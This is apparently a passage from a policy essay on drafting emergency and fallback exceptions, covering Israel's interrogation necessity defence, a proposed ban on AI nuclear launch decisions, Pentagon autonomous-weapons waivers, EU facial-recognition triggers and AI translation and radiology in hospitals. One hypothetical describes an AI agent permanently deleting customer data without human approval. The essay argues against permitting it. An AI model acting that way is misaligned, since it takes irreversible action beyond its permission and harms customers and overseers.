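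The government denied that the methods amounted to torture, but the UN Committee against Torture concluded in 1997 that they did. JTA's *High Court in Israel to Hear Petitions on Shaking Prisoners* quotes a government spokesman who said that interrogators used physical pressure only in "very special instances". The state told the Supreme Court that violent shaking, the harshest method, was a last resort. Yet Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said in 1995 that the service had shaken 8,000 people, according to a UN investigator whom Ginbar quotes. B'Tselem estimated that the service interrogated 1,000 to 1,500 people a year, so 8,000 would be everyone it interrogated over five to eight years. The comparison is rough, because the yearly number was probably higher during the uprising and the quotation does not give the period Rabin meant. But the figure came from the head of the government, and it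 is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that shaking was a last resort.

### The 1999 ruling and the defence it left open

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), before the Supreme Court of Israel, some petitioners argued that nothing could justify physical force in an interrogation. Others accepted that a real ticking bomb might, but pointed out that the security service used force in many other cases. They wanted the court to ban force altogether, even in the rare cases where it might have been justified. This second argument applies to exceptions in general, because it depends on unjustified uses greatly outnumbering justified ones. The state replied that shaking suspects had prevented murderous attacks and that a ban would seriously weaken the service. If the state was right, people would die as a result of a ban.

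The court ruled that the service had no authority to shake suspects, hold them in painful positions or deprive them of sleep to break them. The judges reasoned that the necessity defence could not justify standing permission because it covers a person improvising in an unpredictable situation. Only parliament could authorise such methods in advance. An interrogator facing prosecution could still plead necessity, and the attorney general could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute.

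Under this arrangement, no one can be authorized to break the rule in advance, but someone who breaks it may be excused afterwards. The personal risk should keep violations rare, but in practice it was small. Kotef and Amir count more than 1,450 complaints to the Justice Ministry's inspector since 1992, of which three led to a recommendation for a criminal investigation and none to an indictment. The attorney general issued guidelines in 1999, and the service then wrote its own procedures for consulting superiors before using what it calls "special" methods. An interrogator who knows which acts prosecutors will excuse and has consulted a superior has something close to advance permission.

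The exception also widened to cover attacks that were not immediate, as Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine* explains. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel accepted the necessity defence for the interrogation in 2012 of a man about a hidden store of weapons, although Justice Isaac Amit acknowledged that this was not a classic ticking bomb. The court also upheld the service's consultation procedures. The judges thought that senior officers, who had more experience and information, would restrain the interrogators.

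Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, concluded that the necessity defence had in effect become permission. She still agreed that it made no sense to stop interrogators from consulting their superiors. If the law was going to excuse physical coercion anyway, she argued, openly stated and restrictive rules might be better than a ban that interrogators could get around. The Landau Commission had made much the same argument 31 years earlier, but its rules did not stay restrictive.

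The ruling may still have reduced the use of force considerably. Amit wrote that interrogators' methods, and the circumstances in which they used them, had changed since 1999. Chachko describes a significant reduction, and the government told the court that the service used special methods in only a small fraction of interrogations. None of them gives figures. The evidence that force continued is also incomplete. For *Absolute Prohibition* (2007), B'Tselem and HaMoked collected testimony from 73 Palestinians arrested in 2005 and 2006. Of these, 17 described beatings and 15 described going without sleep for more than 24 hours. The groups said the sample was not representative, but they believed interrogators had approval in advance.

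More recent reports describe worse abuse. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Concluding Observations on Albania, Argentina, Bahrain and Israel* (2025) describes the committee's concern at reports of a de facto state policy of widespread torture in Israel, which had become much worse since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel* adds that Israeli law still allowed the necessity defence and undisclosed "special means". The committee assessed the whole state, including its prisons and army, so its concern does not show how far the security service's exception had widened.

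Israel never enforced a ban on torture that allowed no exceptions, so its history cannot show whether one would have worked. It does show that an exception can return after a court strikes it down if officials may announce in advance which violations they will forgive. The international ban on torture does not depend on this evidence, because the UN convention rules out exceptional circumstances as a justification.

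### A proposed ban on AI nuclear launch decisions

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a ban with no exceptions. Its draft of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee proposed this even though it also urged the military to make the most of AI and autonomous weapons in general.

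The full House of Representatives passed its own version of the act in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The ban was therefore still a proposal then, and it will become law only if the final text that both chambers pass includes it.

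Someone could argue for an exception that lets an AI system launch a retaliatory strike if an attack has killed or cut off everyone with the authority to launch. The prospect of automatic retaliation might also deter such an attack. But the system would have to infer the attack from sensor readings and silent communication lines, and a technical failure could look the same. Nobody could undo a mistaken launch, and a review afterwards would be of little use.

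Because the proposed ban is narrow, it is easier to allow no exceptions. It does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president could still make the launch decision within minutes, using targets an AI system had selected. Software can take over more and more of the work leading up to a decision without anyone breaking the ban.

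### Four questions to ask before writing an exception

A policy writer can choose among the three options by asking how much harm one wrong use could do, whether anyone could reverse it, whether a reviewer could later check that the trigger held, and how often the emergency really occurs. The answers differ greatly between the following two cases. In one, a nurse uses a translation app to ask a patient where it hurts when no interpreter is free. In the other, an AI agent maintaining a company's computer systems permanently deletes customer data without human approval, because storage is running out at night and the engineer on call does not answer.

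| Question | Asking about pain | Deleting customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one wrong use | Usually limited, though a misunderstanding could delay a diagnosis | Possibly the loss of thousands of customers' records |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually, because an interpreter can repeat the questions later | Only if there is a recent backup |
| Can a reviewer check the trigger? | Yes, from interpreter booking records | Yes, from storage and call logs |
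| How often does the emergency occur? | Perhaps several times a month | Perhaps once in several years |

The answers on harm and reversal should count most, because a review can prevent further wrong uses but cannot undo the harm from earlier ones. A written exception is reasonable for questions about pain. If interpreters are unavailable every night, the hospital should hire more or make the app an ordinary option for simple questions, because calling a nightly shortage an emergency would hide the problem.

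Estimates of how often an exception would be needed should come from records where possible. Whoever proposes the exception could list the occasions in the past year when it would have been needed and say what people did instead. A vivid example such as the ticking bomb can make an emergency seem more common than it is, and most uses of the exception may only slightly resemble the example.

The company should keep the ban on deleting customer data, even though it could easily check whether the trigger for an exception had occurred, because the data might be gone by the time it checked. It can instead put a second engineer on call. It can also change what the agent does when storage runs low, for example by letting it pause new uploads or move old files to cheaper storage from which staff can restore them. Taking these steps by mistake would do little harm, so the company could allow them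 routinely, without an emergency exception.

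## Writing an emergency clause, with the US autonomous weapons directive as the test case

An organisation that allows an exception must define when people may use it. This is hard for emergencies because nobody can list every future crisis, and a word such as "urgent" seems to make a list unnecessary. Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, is a useful test of such wording because its emergency clause exists in two public versions. The US Department of Defense issued the first in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023.

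Both versions require two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use), each by three senior officials. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack as intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, can waive these reviews.

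| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may request one | Three officials, joined by "and" | Four officials, joined by "or" |
| Legal review during a waiver | Expressly kept | Not mentioned |
| Exempt defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles | Weapon on site or on board | Weapon may also be elsewhere on a network |
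| Exempt defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | None | Included |
| Targets of exempt defensive weapons | Anything except people | Materiel (military equipment) |
| Written record that an exemption applies | No such duty | Required |

### The waiver clause

The deletion of "operational" may matter. US military procurement has long used the term "urgent operational need" for a gap in a current or expected operation that could cost lives or make a critical mission fail. The 2012 phrase resembled that term, although the directive did not refer to it. An official applying the phrase would at least have had to ask which operation needed the weapon. Without that word, "urgent military need" could also describe a wish to have a weapon before a rival does. Neither version defines its phrase, so the deletion could equally have been stylistic.

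The change from "and" to "or" can also be read in two ways. The 2012 text may have required the three officials to request a waiver jointly, in which case any of them could have blocked it by refusing to sign. Under the 2023 text, one official is enough. Since the same officials carry out the senior review, one who expected a colleague to reject a weapon could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review instead. But the 2012 text may have meant that each official could request a waiver alone, in which case the new wording only removed an ambiguity. The number of officials rose from three to four because the department had split one of the three offices in two.

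The third change concerns legal review. In 2012 the Deputy Secretary could waive the listed requirements "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 clause covers all the requirements in its section, including the legal review. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon that they buy or modify, and a waiver does not affect that duty or the general rules on testing. But a waiver can now remove the check by senior officials that the legal review has taken place, in coordination with the department's General Counsel. A service under pressure to field a weapon could then rely on its own lawyers alone.

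The 2023 clause is better drafted in one respect. The 2012 directive required senior approval in two places, its main policy and an enclosure, but its waiver mentioned only the enclosure. Someone could have argued that the main policy still required approval. The 2023 clause mentions both places.

### The exempt weapons

The exemptions may matter more than the waiver, because senior officials never review an exempt weapon. In 2012 the main exemption for autonomous weapons covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were "time-critical" or too numerous for people to handle. A ship's crew facing a dozen incoming missiles, for example, may have only seconds to respond. The exemption required a human to supervise the weapon and did not allow it to select people as targets.

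The 2023 text extends this exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon does not have to be at the base or on the ship it protects. This distance affects supervision, because a sailor on a ship under attack can see the missiles and the surrounding traffic, while the operator of a launcher many miles away may depend entirely on network data.

The directive also has a new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It does not require the attack to be time-critical or overwhelming, or the defence to be local. The original exemption made sense because people would die if the weapon waited for approval of each shot. When an empty boat is attacked, the loss is equipment, so the case for letting software choose targets is weaker, yet the new exemption has fewer conditions than the old one. It will also cover more weapons as the military buys more uncrewed vehicles, without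 any change in the text.

Other changes made the directive stricter. A weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval. The department's procurement rules must also require staff to document why a weapon is exempt, which staff should do before development and again before fielding. The document makes it possible to check the decision later, though the directive does not require anyone outside the programme to read it.

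The restriction to materiel is a smaller concession than it appears, because the 2012 text already barred these weapons from selecting people as targets. The revision also dropped a sentence from 2012 on what semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must do when they lose communications.

### Whether the revision widened anything

In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, Garamone (2023) described the core of the directive as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. On this view, the revision was mainly a clarification. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense agreed that it made the approval process clearer, but thought this would make approval easier to get. "It's not a policy of self-restraint," said Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on such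 weapons.

Both descriptions can be true, because a clearer route to approval helps people who want it. The networked and uncrewed exemptions cover weapons that needed senior review under the 2012 text, so they widened the written exception. The waiver clause probably became broader too, but that depends on how officials had read the earlier version.

There is no public evidence that use of the waiver has widened. As of 2019, no weapon was publicly known to have needed senior review, so no waiver was known to have been needed either. Less information is available for later years, and Breaking Defense contrasted the department's vague answers in 2023 with its clear statement in 2019. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. In January 2025,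 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) still said that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, and that no US policy prohibits them.

This silence could mean that there have been no waivers or several. Finding out what officials have done would require a record of requests and decisions, because a rewritten clause shows only what they are allowed to do.

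### Telling Congress about waivers

Congress has since required such a record. Under 10 U.S.C. 130g, in effect since 18 December 2025, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration, and a description of the weapon or technology. CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, *10 USC 130g* (2025), shows that another section has the same number, so anyone looking it up will need to check the title.

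The law adds two things missing from the waiver clause, a record and a duration, but the "anticipated duration" is a forecast and does not end the waiver. The committees hear about a waiver only after it is in force, and this section gives them no power to reject it. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and the department does not have to publish it.

Congress also asked for a yearly report, which gives the notices some context. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the department must list which lethal autonomous weapons senior officials have approved, which received a waiver, which are still under review and which officials did not approve. The first report was due by the end of 2025, and the requirement ends in 2029. The committees can use these lists to calculate an exception rate. With two waivers, six approvals and two refusals, for example, the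 rate would be 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, leaving out undecided cases.

Exempt weapons would not appear in that calculation, so the department could lower the rate by exempting more weapons, just as a hospital could by exempting discharge instructions. Adding a count of exempt weapons to the yearly report would reveal any such increase. The documents that the 2023 directive requires for each exemption should make them fairly easy to count.

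The act that created the 30-day notice also amended the yearly report. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that the report's list of waivers must now include waivers of "any legal review". This suggests that members of Congress noticed the change to legal review and thought the 2023 wording might allow such a waiver. The 2012 text ruled out these waivers, whereas the amendment only requires reporting them to the committees.

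### The order to write a third version

The directive is now due for another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article on plans for a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems, does not mention one. An omission from one article is weak evidence, and the department could have issued a revision without releasing it. If it did, a law described by the Congressional Research Service required it to notify the defence committees within 30 days and explain the change. Until a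 replacement is released, the 2023 version is the latest one that outsiders can examine.

The next version of the directive could loosen or tighten the rules. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. That would bring more systems under the main rule and probably lead to more requests for exceptions.

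The memorandum has its own exception clause. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but may grant waivers. Each waiver can last at most a year, and the head of the agency must personally report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The directive's waiver clause lacks both a time limit and a required record. The memorandum's clause is much looser about the trigger. A waiver must be necessary for national security, and the permitted grounds include "operational imperatives" and "other mission-critical applications", so an agency that wants to keep a supplier will seldom have trouble calling its work mission-critical.

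"Urgent" has a similar problem in an organisation that treats all its work as urgent. The memo that Vincent obtained describes the team creating the new command as "moving out with urgency" to have it working by October 2027. This is ordinary language about a deadline and has nothing to do with waivers, but an official who uses the word this way every day may not read "urgent military need" as a higher standard.

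The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would make the review process law, so the department could no longer remove it by rewriting its own directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The draft does not specify what counts as urgent.

### "Good cause" in US rulemaking

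US federal rulemaking provides a longer record of how officials use a vague exception. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before making it final. The agency can skip this step if it finds for "good cause" that it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must publish this finding and its reasons with the regulation.

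The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined regulations from 2003 to 2010 in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). Agencies issued about 35% of major regulations (roughly, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and about 44% of other regulations without first publishing a proposal. They cited good cause for skipping the proposal in 77% of those major regulations and 61% of the non-major ones. Multiplying these percentages shows that agencies used the good cause exception for about 27% of the regulations in each group.

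A quarter of regulations is a high rate for an exception, but this exception covers more than emergencies. "Unnecessary" covers routine corrections that nobody would want to comment on, and "contrary to the public interest" can cover cases where advance warning would defeat the purpose. By putting minor corrections and real crises under one phrase, Congress made the total hard to interpret. The writer of an AI policy can avoid this by exempting trivial changes separately and keeping the emergency clause for emergencies.

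The figures also don't show that use was growing. The same office had found that about half of the final regulatory actions published in 1997 came without a proposal. The two studies counted somewhat different things, but together they suggest heavy use over a long period rather than a steady rise.

In the auditors' sample of 123 major regulations issued without a proposal, agencies asked for comments on 77 after issuing them. For 26 of those 77, about a third, the agencies never responded to the comments they received. In those cases, they had in effect skipped consultation altogether, although the time pressure that led them to issue the regulation without it had presumably passed.

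In April 2025 a presidential memorandum read the good-cause exception more loosely, with no emergency involved. It told agencies to repeal regulations that they considered clearly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to do so without public comment where the exception allowed it. The rationale was that comments are unnecessary when a regulation is unlawful anyway. But people would often want to dispute whether the regulation is unlawful, and an official who is already sure of the answer can find consultation "unnecessary" in almost any case.

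The good-cause exception has a safeguard that the weapons waiver lacks. People affected by a regulation can read the agency's reasons and sue, and courts have often held that agencies must use the exception narrowly. A vague trigger is more dangerous when nobody outside the organisation can challenge each use, as with a waiver for a secret weapon, so the wording in those cases needs to be more precise.

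### Listed triggers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach to drafting. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people in public places, except where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
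- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A reviewer can check the last of these against a charge sheet and the criminal code, which is much easier than deciding whether a need was urgent. Police must also confine the search to specific people, and they normally need prior permission from a court or an independent authority. In a justified urgent case they can start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. "Urgent" is still undefined, but if police misjudge it, the mistake can last only a short time before somebody else decides.

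The list leaves room for wide use. It does not require a missing person to be in danger, so it covers an adult who has chosen to leave home as well as a lost child. A threat to life must be "imminent", but a terrorist threat need only be "foreseeable", which could be true all year in a large city. National parliaments could also bring more suspects within the third purpose by raising maximum sentences for the listed crimes. The ban covers only live identification. Separate, weaker rules apply to searches of recorded footage, so police who cannot meet a trigger may be able to wait and search the recording.

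EU countries can also allow fewer of the exceptions, or none. The main advantage of a list of triggers over a phrase such as "urgent need" is that outsiders can more easily tell when police have broken the rule, though a list does not guarantee that police will obey it.

### Rewriting the waiver

The waiver in Directive 3000.09 could use the same method. The following version is only an illustration, and the periods in it are choices that the department would have to defend:

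The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive senior review of one weapon for one named operation if the written request shows that:

1. an enemy has attacked US or allied forces in that operation within the past 30 days, or a named intelligence office expects an attack on them within the next 30;
2. the weapon would counter that kind of attack, and no approved weapon available to those forces could do so;
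3. the reviewers have received the full file and have stated that they cannot decide before the forces need the weapon; and
4. lawyers have completed their review, and the weapon has passed the tests that the directive requires.

The waiver covers only the targets and area named in the request, and ends on a stated date.

Each condition points to a record that a reviewer can find later, such as an attack report, an intelligence assessment or a dated message from the reviewers. The third condition also distinguishes a shortage of time from a dislike of the review. If the reviewers could decide by Friday and the forces don't need the weapon until Monday, they don't need a waiver.

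An office could still create its own emergency by sending the file late. Refusing the waiver for that reason would punish the troops for someone else's delay, so the request should state when the office first knew of the need. Five late files from the same office would suggest that it had learned to use the waiver to avoid review, though a single late file may be an accident.

The draft needs testing on borderline cases. Suppose drones have attacked a base on four nights in two weeks. The commander wants to use an autonomous munition that searches for the launch vehicles, about 25 miles away, and destroys them without further instructions. This is not local defence, so no exemption applies. The legal review and tests are complete, but the reviewers need three more weeks. Piloted aircraft can attack the vehicles but usually arrive after the crews have driven away.

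The first, third and fourth conditions hold. The second is unclear, because the aircraft could counter the attacks in principle but have mostly failed to. One official would grant the waiver and another would refuse it, so the draft has failed its first test. A better second condition would require that the forces have tried the approved weapons without stopping the attacks, or that the request explain why each would fail. Officials could then decide by checking flight records. The base would qualify if its aircraft had repeatedly flown and missed, but not if nobody had sent them.

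In the other case, no one has attacked. A rival is gathering ships, and an intelligence office thinks an invasion is possible within six months. A commander wants to send thousands of the same munitions to island bases immediately, because supply ships may be unable to reach the bases once fighting starts. Many people would call this an urgent military need. The 2012 wording would be harder to apply, because there is no operation yet.

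The redrafted clause clearly rules out a waiver here, because the expected attack is more than 30 days away and the reviewers probably have time to decide. A serious objection is that if the review takes longer than planned, the troops may have to fight without a weapon that could have saved them. The department could reduce this risk by shipping the munitions with their autonomous mode locked until the reviewers approve it. It could also change 30 days to 180, which would allow a waiver in this case. But tension between rival powers can last for decades, and an intelligence office might renew a six-month warning many times. The condition would then hold almost permanently, and the waiver would become an ordinary way to field weapons.

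No list of conditions will cover every emergency. In a crisis that meets none of them, the Deputy Secretary, who issues the directive, could amend the clause and would then have to explain the change to Congress within 30 days. That is slower and more conspicuous than interpreting "urgent" broadly. But the Deputy Secretary could also remove strict conditions this way, which is an argument for putting them in law, as the Senate committee proposes to do with the review itself.

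A policy writer can run an easier version of this test before a clause takes effect. Two people who did not write the clause read the same 20 past or invented cases and independently decide whether the trigger is met in each. If each says yes to about half, they would agree on about 10 by chance, so agreement on only 12 means the wording gives them little guidance. The cases they disagree on show which condition needs rewriting.

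## Writing a clause for when no human is available

A clause for fallback use depends largely on how many qualified people the organisation puts on duty, whereas an emergency clause usually depends on outside events. The organisation also saves on wages when an AI system does the work alone, so its managers have a reason to let the clause apply more often.

### How staffing sets the fallback share

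In 1917 the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published a formula for how often telephone callers would find every line busy. The same formula gives the share of cases that go to an AI system because everyone qualified to handle them is busy.

Suppose a hospital employs telephone interpreters, and staff may use a translation app whenever all of them are on calls. Let λ be the average number of calls per hour, h the average length of a call in hours, and n the number of interpreters on duty. The load, a, is λ × h. The share of calls that go to the app, B, is then:

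B = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ ÷ n!)

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Twelve calls an hour at 15 minutes each make a load of 12 × 0.25 = 3. With four interpreters, the top of the fraction is 81 ÷ 24 = 3.375 and the bottom is 1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 3.375 = 16.375, so the app takes 20.6% of calls.

| Interpreters on duty | Share of calls that go to the app | Calls to the app in a 12-hour night | Share of time each interpreter is busy |
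|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.2% | 3 | 42% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 8 | 47% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 16 | 53% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 30 | 60% |

Cutting the team from seven interpreters to four, a reduction of 43%, makes fallback use more than nine times as common, even if staff use the app only when every interpreter is busy. A manager might still make the cut in good faith, because the last column shows that each of the seven interpreters spends more than half the night waiting for a call, which makes the team look too large.

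The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any interpreter can take any call, and that a call goes to the app at once if nobody is free. It needs only the average call length, however much the lengths vary. Real hospitals usually fit these assumptions less neatly. Calls bunch together after a road accident or during ward rounds, which raises the share going to the app at those times. Language matters even more. If each of the seven interpreters covered a different language and the calls were evenly divided among them, the app would take 30% of calls instead of 2.2%.

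Sharing interpreters between hospitals reduces use of the app. Ten hospitals with four interpreters each would send 20.6% of their calls to the app. If they pooled their 40 interpreters, everyone would be busy for only 1.4% of calls. A hospital can therefore often share interpreters instead of hiring more or using the fallback. The Alberta Medical Association describes one such service, which staff of the Canadian province's public health system can reach from their own phones at any hour, in roughly 240 languages. When staff with access to a service like that report that no interpreter was available, the reason may often be that nobody called.

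### The US rules on interpreters and machine translation

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money, and its regulations cover patients with limited English. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood on 20 July 2026, requires a hospital to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient needs one to access care. Unless the patient has asked in private for a companion to interpret, an unqualified adult may do so only in an emergency that imminently threatens the public or someone's safety or welfare, and only while staff look for a qualified interpreter because none is "immediately available". When the qualified interpreter arrives, they must confirm or add to what the first person conveyed.

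This is a good model for a fallback clause because a staff shortage alone does not trigger it. A hospital with no interpreters at night still couldn't ask a visitor to explain a routine discharge. The clause also includes a check, and the exception ends when the interpreter arrives. Its weakness is that the regulation doesn't define "immediately available" or set a minimum number of interpreters, so a hospital can still employ so few that real emergencies without one become more common.

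That exception covers people who interpret, and the regulation has no equivalent for machine translation. If a hospital uses machine translation for a text that is critical to a patient's rights or care, or where accuracy is essential, a qualified human translator must review the result. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, added some flexibility. If a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help, machine translation "may be reasonable" while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter is not binding, so a hospital that relies on it has less protection than one that relies on the regulation.

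Lawyers also disagree about whether the review requirement covers speech. The HHS Office for Civil Rights described machine translation as "text based". Youdelman and de Kervor (2025) read the term as including spoken translation in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*, a guide from the National Health Law Program, an advocacy organisation. On the narrower reading, a nurse who talks to a patient through a voice app has no duty to get the translation reviewed, although the hospital must still offer an interpreter. Even on the wider reading, nobody can review the translation of a live conversation before the patient hears it. A translator can check it afterwards only if the app keeps a recording or transcript.

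The rule has survived two recent legal changes. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the rule's national-origin protections, which cover language. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced an end to liability for unintentional discrimination under an older law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. According to LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, that change applies only to Title VI. Patients with limited English have still lost one of their two ways to challenge a hospital whose staffing unintentionally disadvantaged them.

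### What hospital staff do in practice

In many emergency departments, going without a professional interpreter is already normal. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* and found that patients who needed an interpreter got a professional one in 29% of visits. The rate was 49% for children and 16% for adults. It was 33% in the United States and 1.8% in the only British study. The researchers excluded patients who had declined an interpreter or seen a clinician who spoke their language, so those reasons don't explain the low rates.

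Results varied widely around the average. Most of the studies covered a single hospital, and the researchers calculated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 0% to 79%. They didn't establish how often an interpreter had been available, or how often staff used a relative, an app or nothing at all. But they found no trend in studies dating from 1997 to 2025, which counts against the idea that hospitals slowly moved away from using interpreters. Following the rule seems never to have become routine in these departments. A new clause that allows an app when no interpreter is available could therefore cover most cases from its first day.

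For *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, Ficerai-Garland, Groves and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians from a US children's hospital and 20 parents or other caregivers. One Pashto-speaking caregiver described the kind of situation a fallback clause is meant for. She had taken her daughter to a doctor for severe tooth pain, and nobody could get an interpreter. She put everything into Google Translate because it was "our only option".

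Other uses went further. An intensive care doctor had switched to Google Translate several times because the telephone interpreter was hard to hear or seemed to be getting things wrong. The doctor may have been right to do so, but the condition had changed from "no interpreter" to "no good interpreter", and someone who doesn't speak the language can easily misjudge how good an interpreter is. Some caregivers also wanted to use AI for quick questions when getting an interpreter seemed like too much trouble. One nurse practitioner worried that the hospital might respond to AI by employing fewer interpreters, in which case fallback use would create the shortage that justifies it. The interviews show that people have thought of this, but not how often it happens.

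Fallback use is also common outside hospitals. Nunes Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 British professionals in health and social care, law, the police and the emergency services. A third had used machine translation at work, most often to communicate with someone in the same place. The survey counted only translations that no human had edited.

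Whether this is dangerous depends on the tool and the language. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, used recorded speech from real clinics in six languages and found an error rate of 33.3% for the app and 4.8% for the interpreters. The app made more errors in less common languages. Hospitals are likely to have the fewest interpreters for these languages, so staff may rely on the app most for the languages it translates least accurately.

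Other tools do better. *Evaluating LingualAI* compared an AI translation system with certified medical interpreters and found it not meaningfully worse at conveying medical terms, meaning and the complete message, though the interpreters were better at grammar, fluency and cultural fit. The researchers suggested using such systems when interpreters are unavailable or delayed. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* reached a similar conclusion about Google Translate for non-critical cases, provided that staff use it carefully and hospitals write guidelines.

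These findings support a fallback clause if the alternative is no communication at all. But a hospital that cuts its interpreters has chosen that alternative, so a fair comparison would be between the app and the interpreters the hospital could have kept. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* makes this distinction explicitly, leaving aside whether AI is better than nothing and warning against treating it as an acceptable substitute in routine care.

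### Reading scans without a radiologist

In radiology, the rule for letting AI work alone can also depend on the scan instead of the staff rota. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal. Radiologists read the rest. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. A suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test, so the software doesn't make the diagnosis. Many places that need this screening have few radiologists.

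In both cases the permission is a standing exemption, and cutting the number of radiologists does not make it cover more scans. The exemption could still widen if someone lowered the software's confidence threshold for classifying a scan as normal, but that setting is recorded, so a reviewer could find the change.

A clause that sends scans to AI whenever the radiologists are busy selects them by when they arrive, so the software receives difficult scans as well as easy ones. It may even receive a higher share of difficult scans than usual, because radiologists are most likely to be busy after a serious accident. Evidence that software is safe for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe as a fallback for everything else.

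Remote radiology shows how night cover can grow. In the early 2000s, small American hospitals often had no radiologist awake at night. An emergency doctor or a trainee might read a scan alone until morning, or a radiologist who had worked all day might have to get up. NightHawk Radiology Services, an Idaho company founded in 2001, employed American-trained radiologists in Australia, where it was daytime. They sent back a preliminary report overnight, and the hospital's own radiologist usually wrote the final one in the morning. Similar companies later sold final reports and daytime cover too.

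A service that began as a stopgap for nights had become an ordinary way to run a radiology department. Volokh's point about costs applies here, because a hospital that already had the contract and the data link could extend the service to daytime at little extra expense. Some local radiologists objected that remote colleagues didn't know the patients or the referring doctors, and that the same companies were competing for their contracts.

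There is a strong case that the change improved care. An alert radiologist on the other side of the world is probably better than an exhausted one nearby, and a small hospital could get a specialist in brain scans whom it could never have employed. Pooling helps here too, since one large group of radiologists can cover many hospitals with little waiting. The main requirement, that a qualified radiologist read the scan, still applied day and night.

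Because of that requirement, the precedent only partly supports AI. When hospitals stopped having a second radiologist check the remote reports every morning, they relied on the first radiologist's training and licence. A hospital that wants to drop the morning check on an AI system's night-time reports would need evidence about that system. The morning checks can supply it if the hospital records how often the radiologist disagreed with the system and how serious its mistakes were.

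### When a weapon loses contact with its operator

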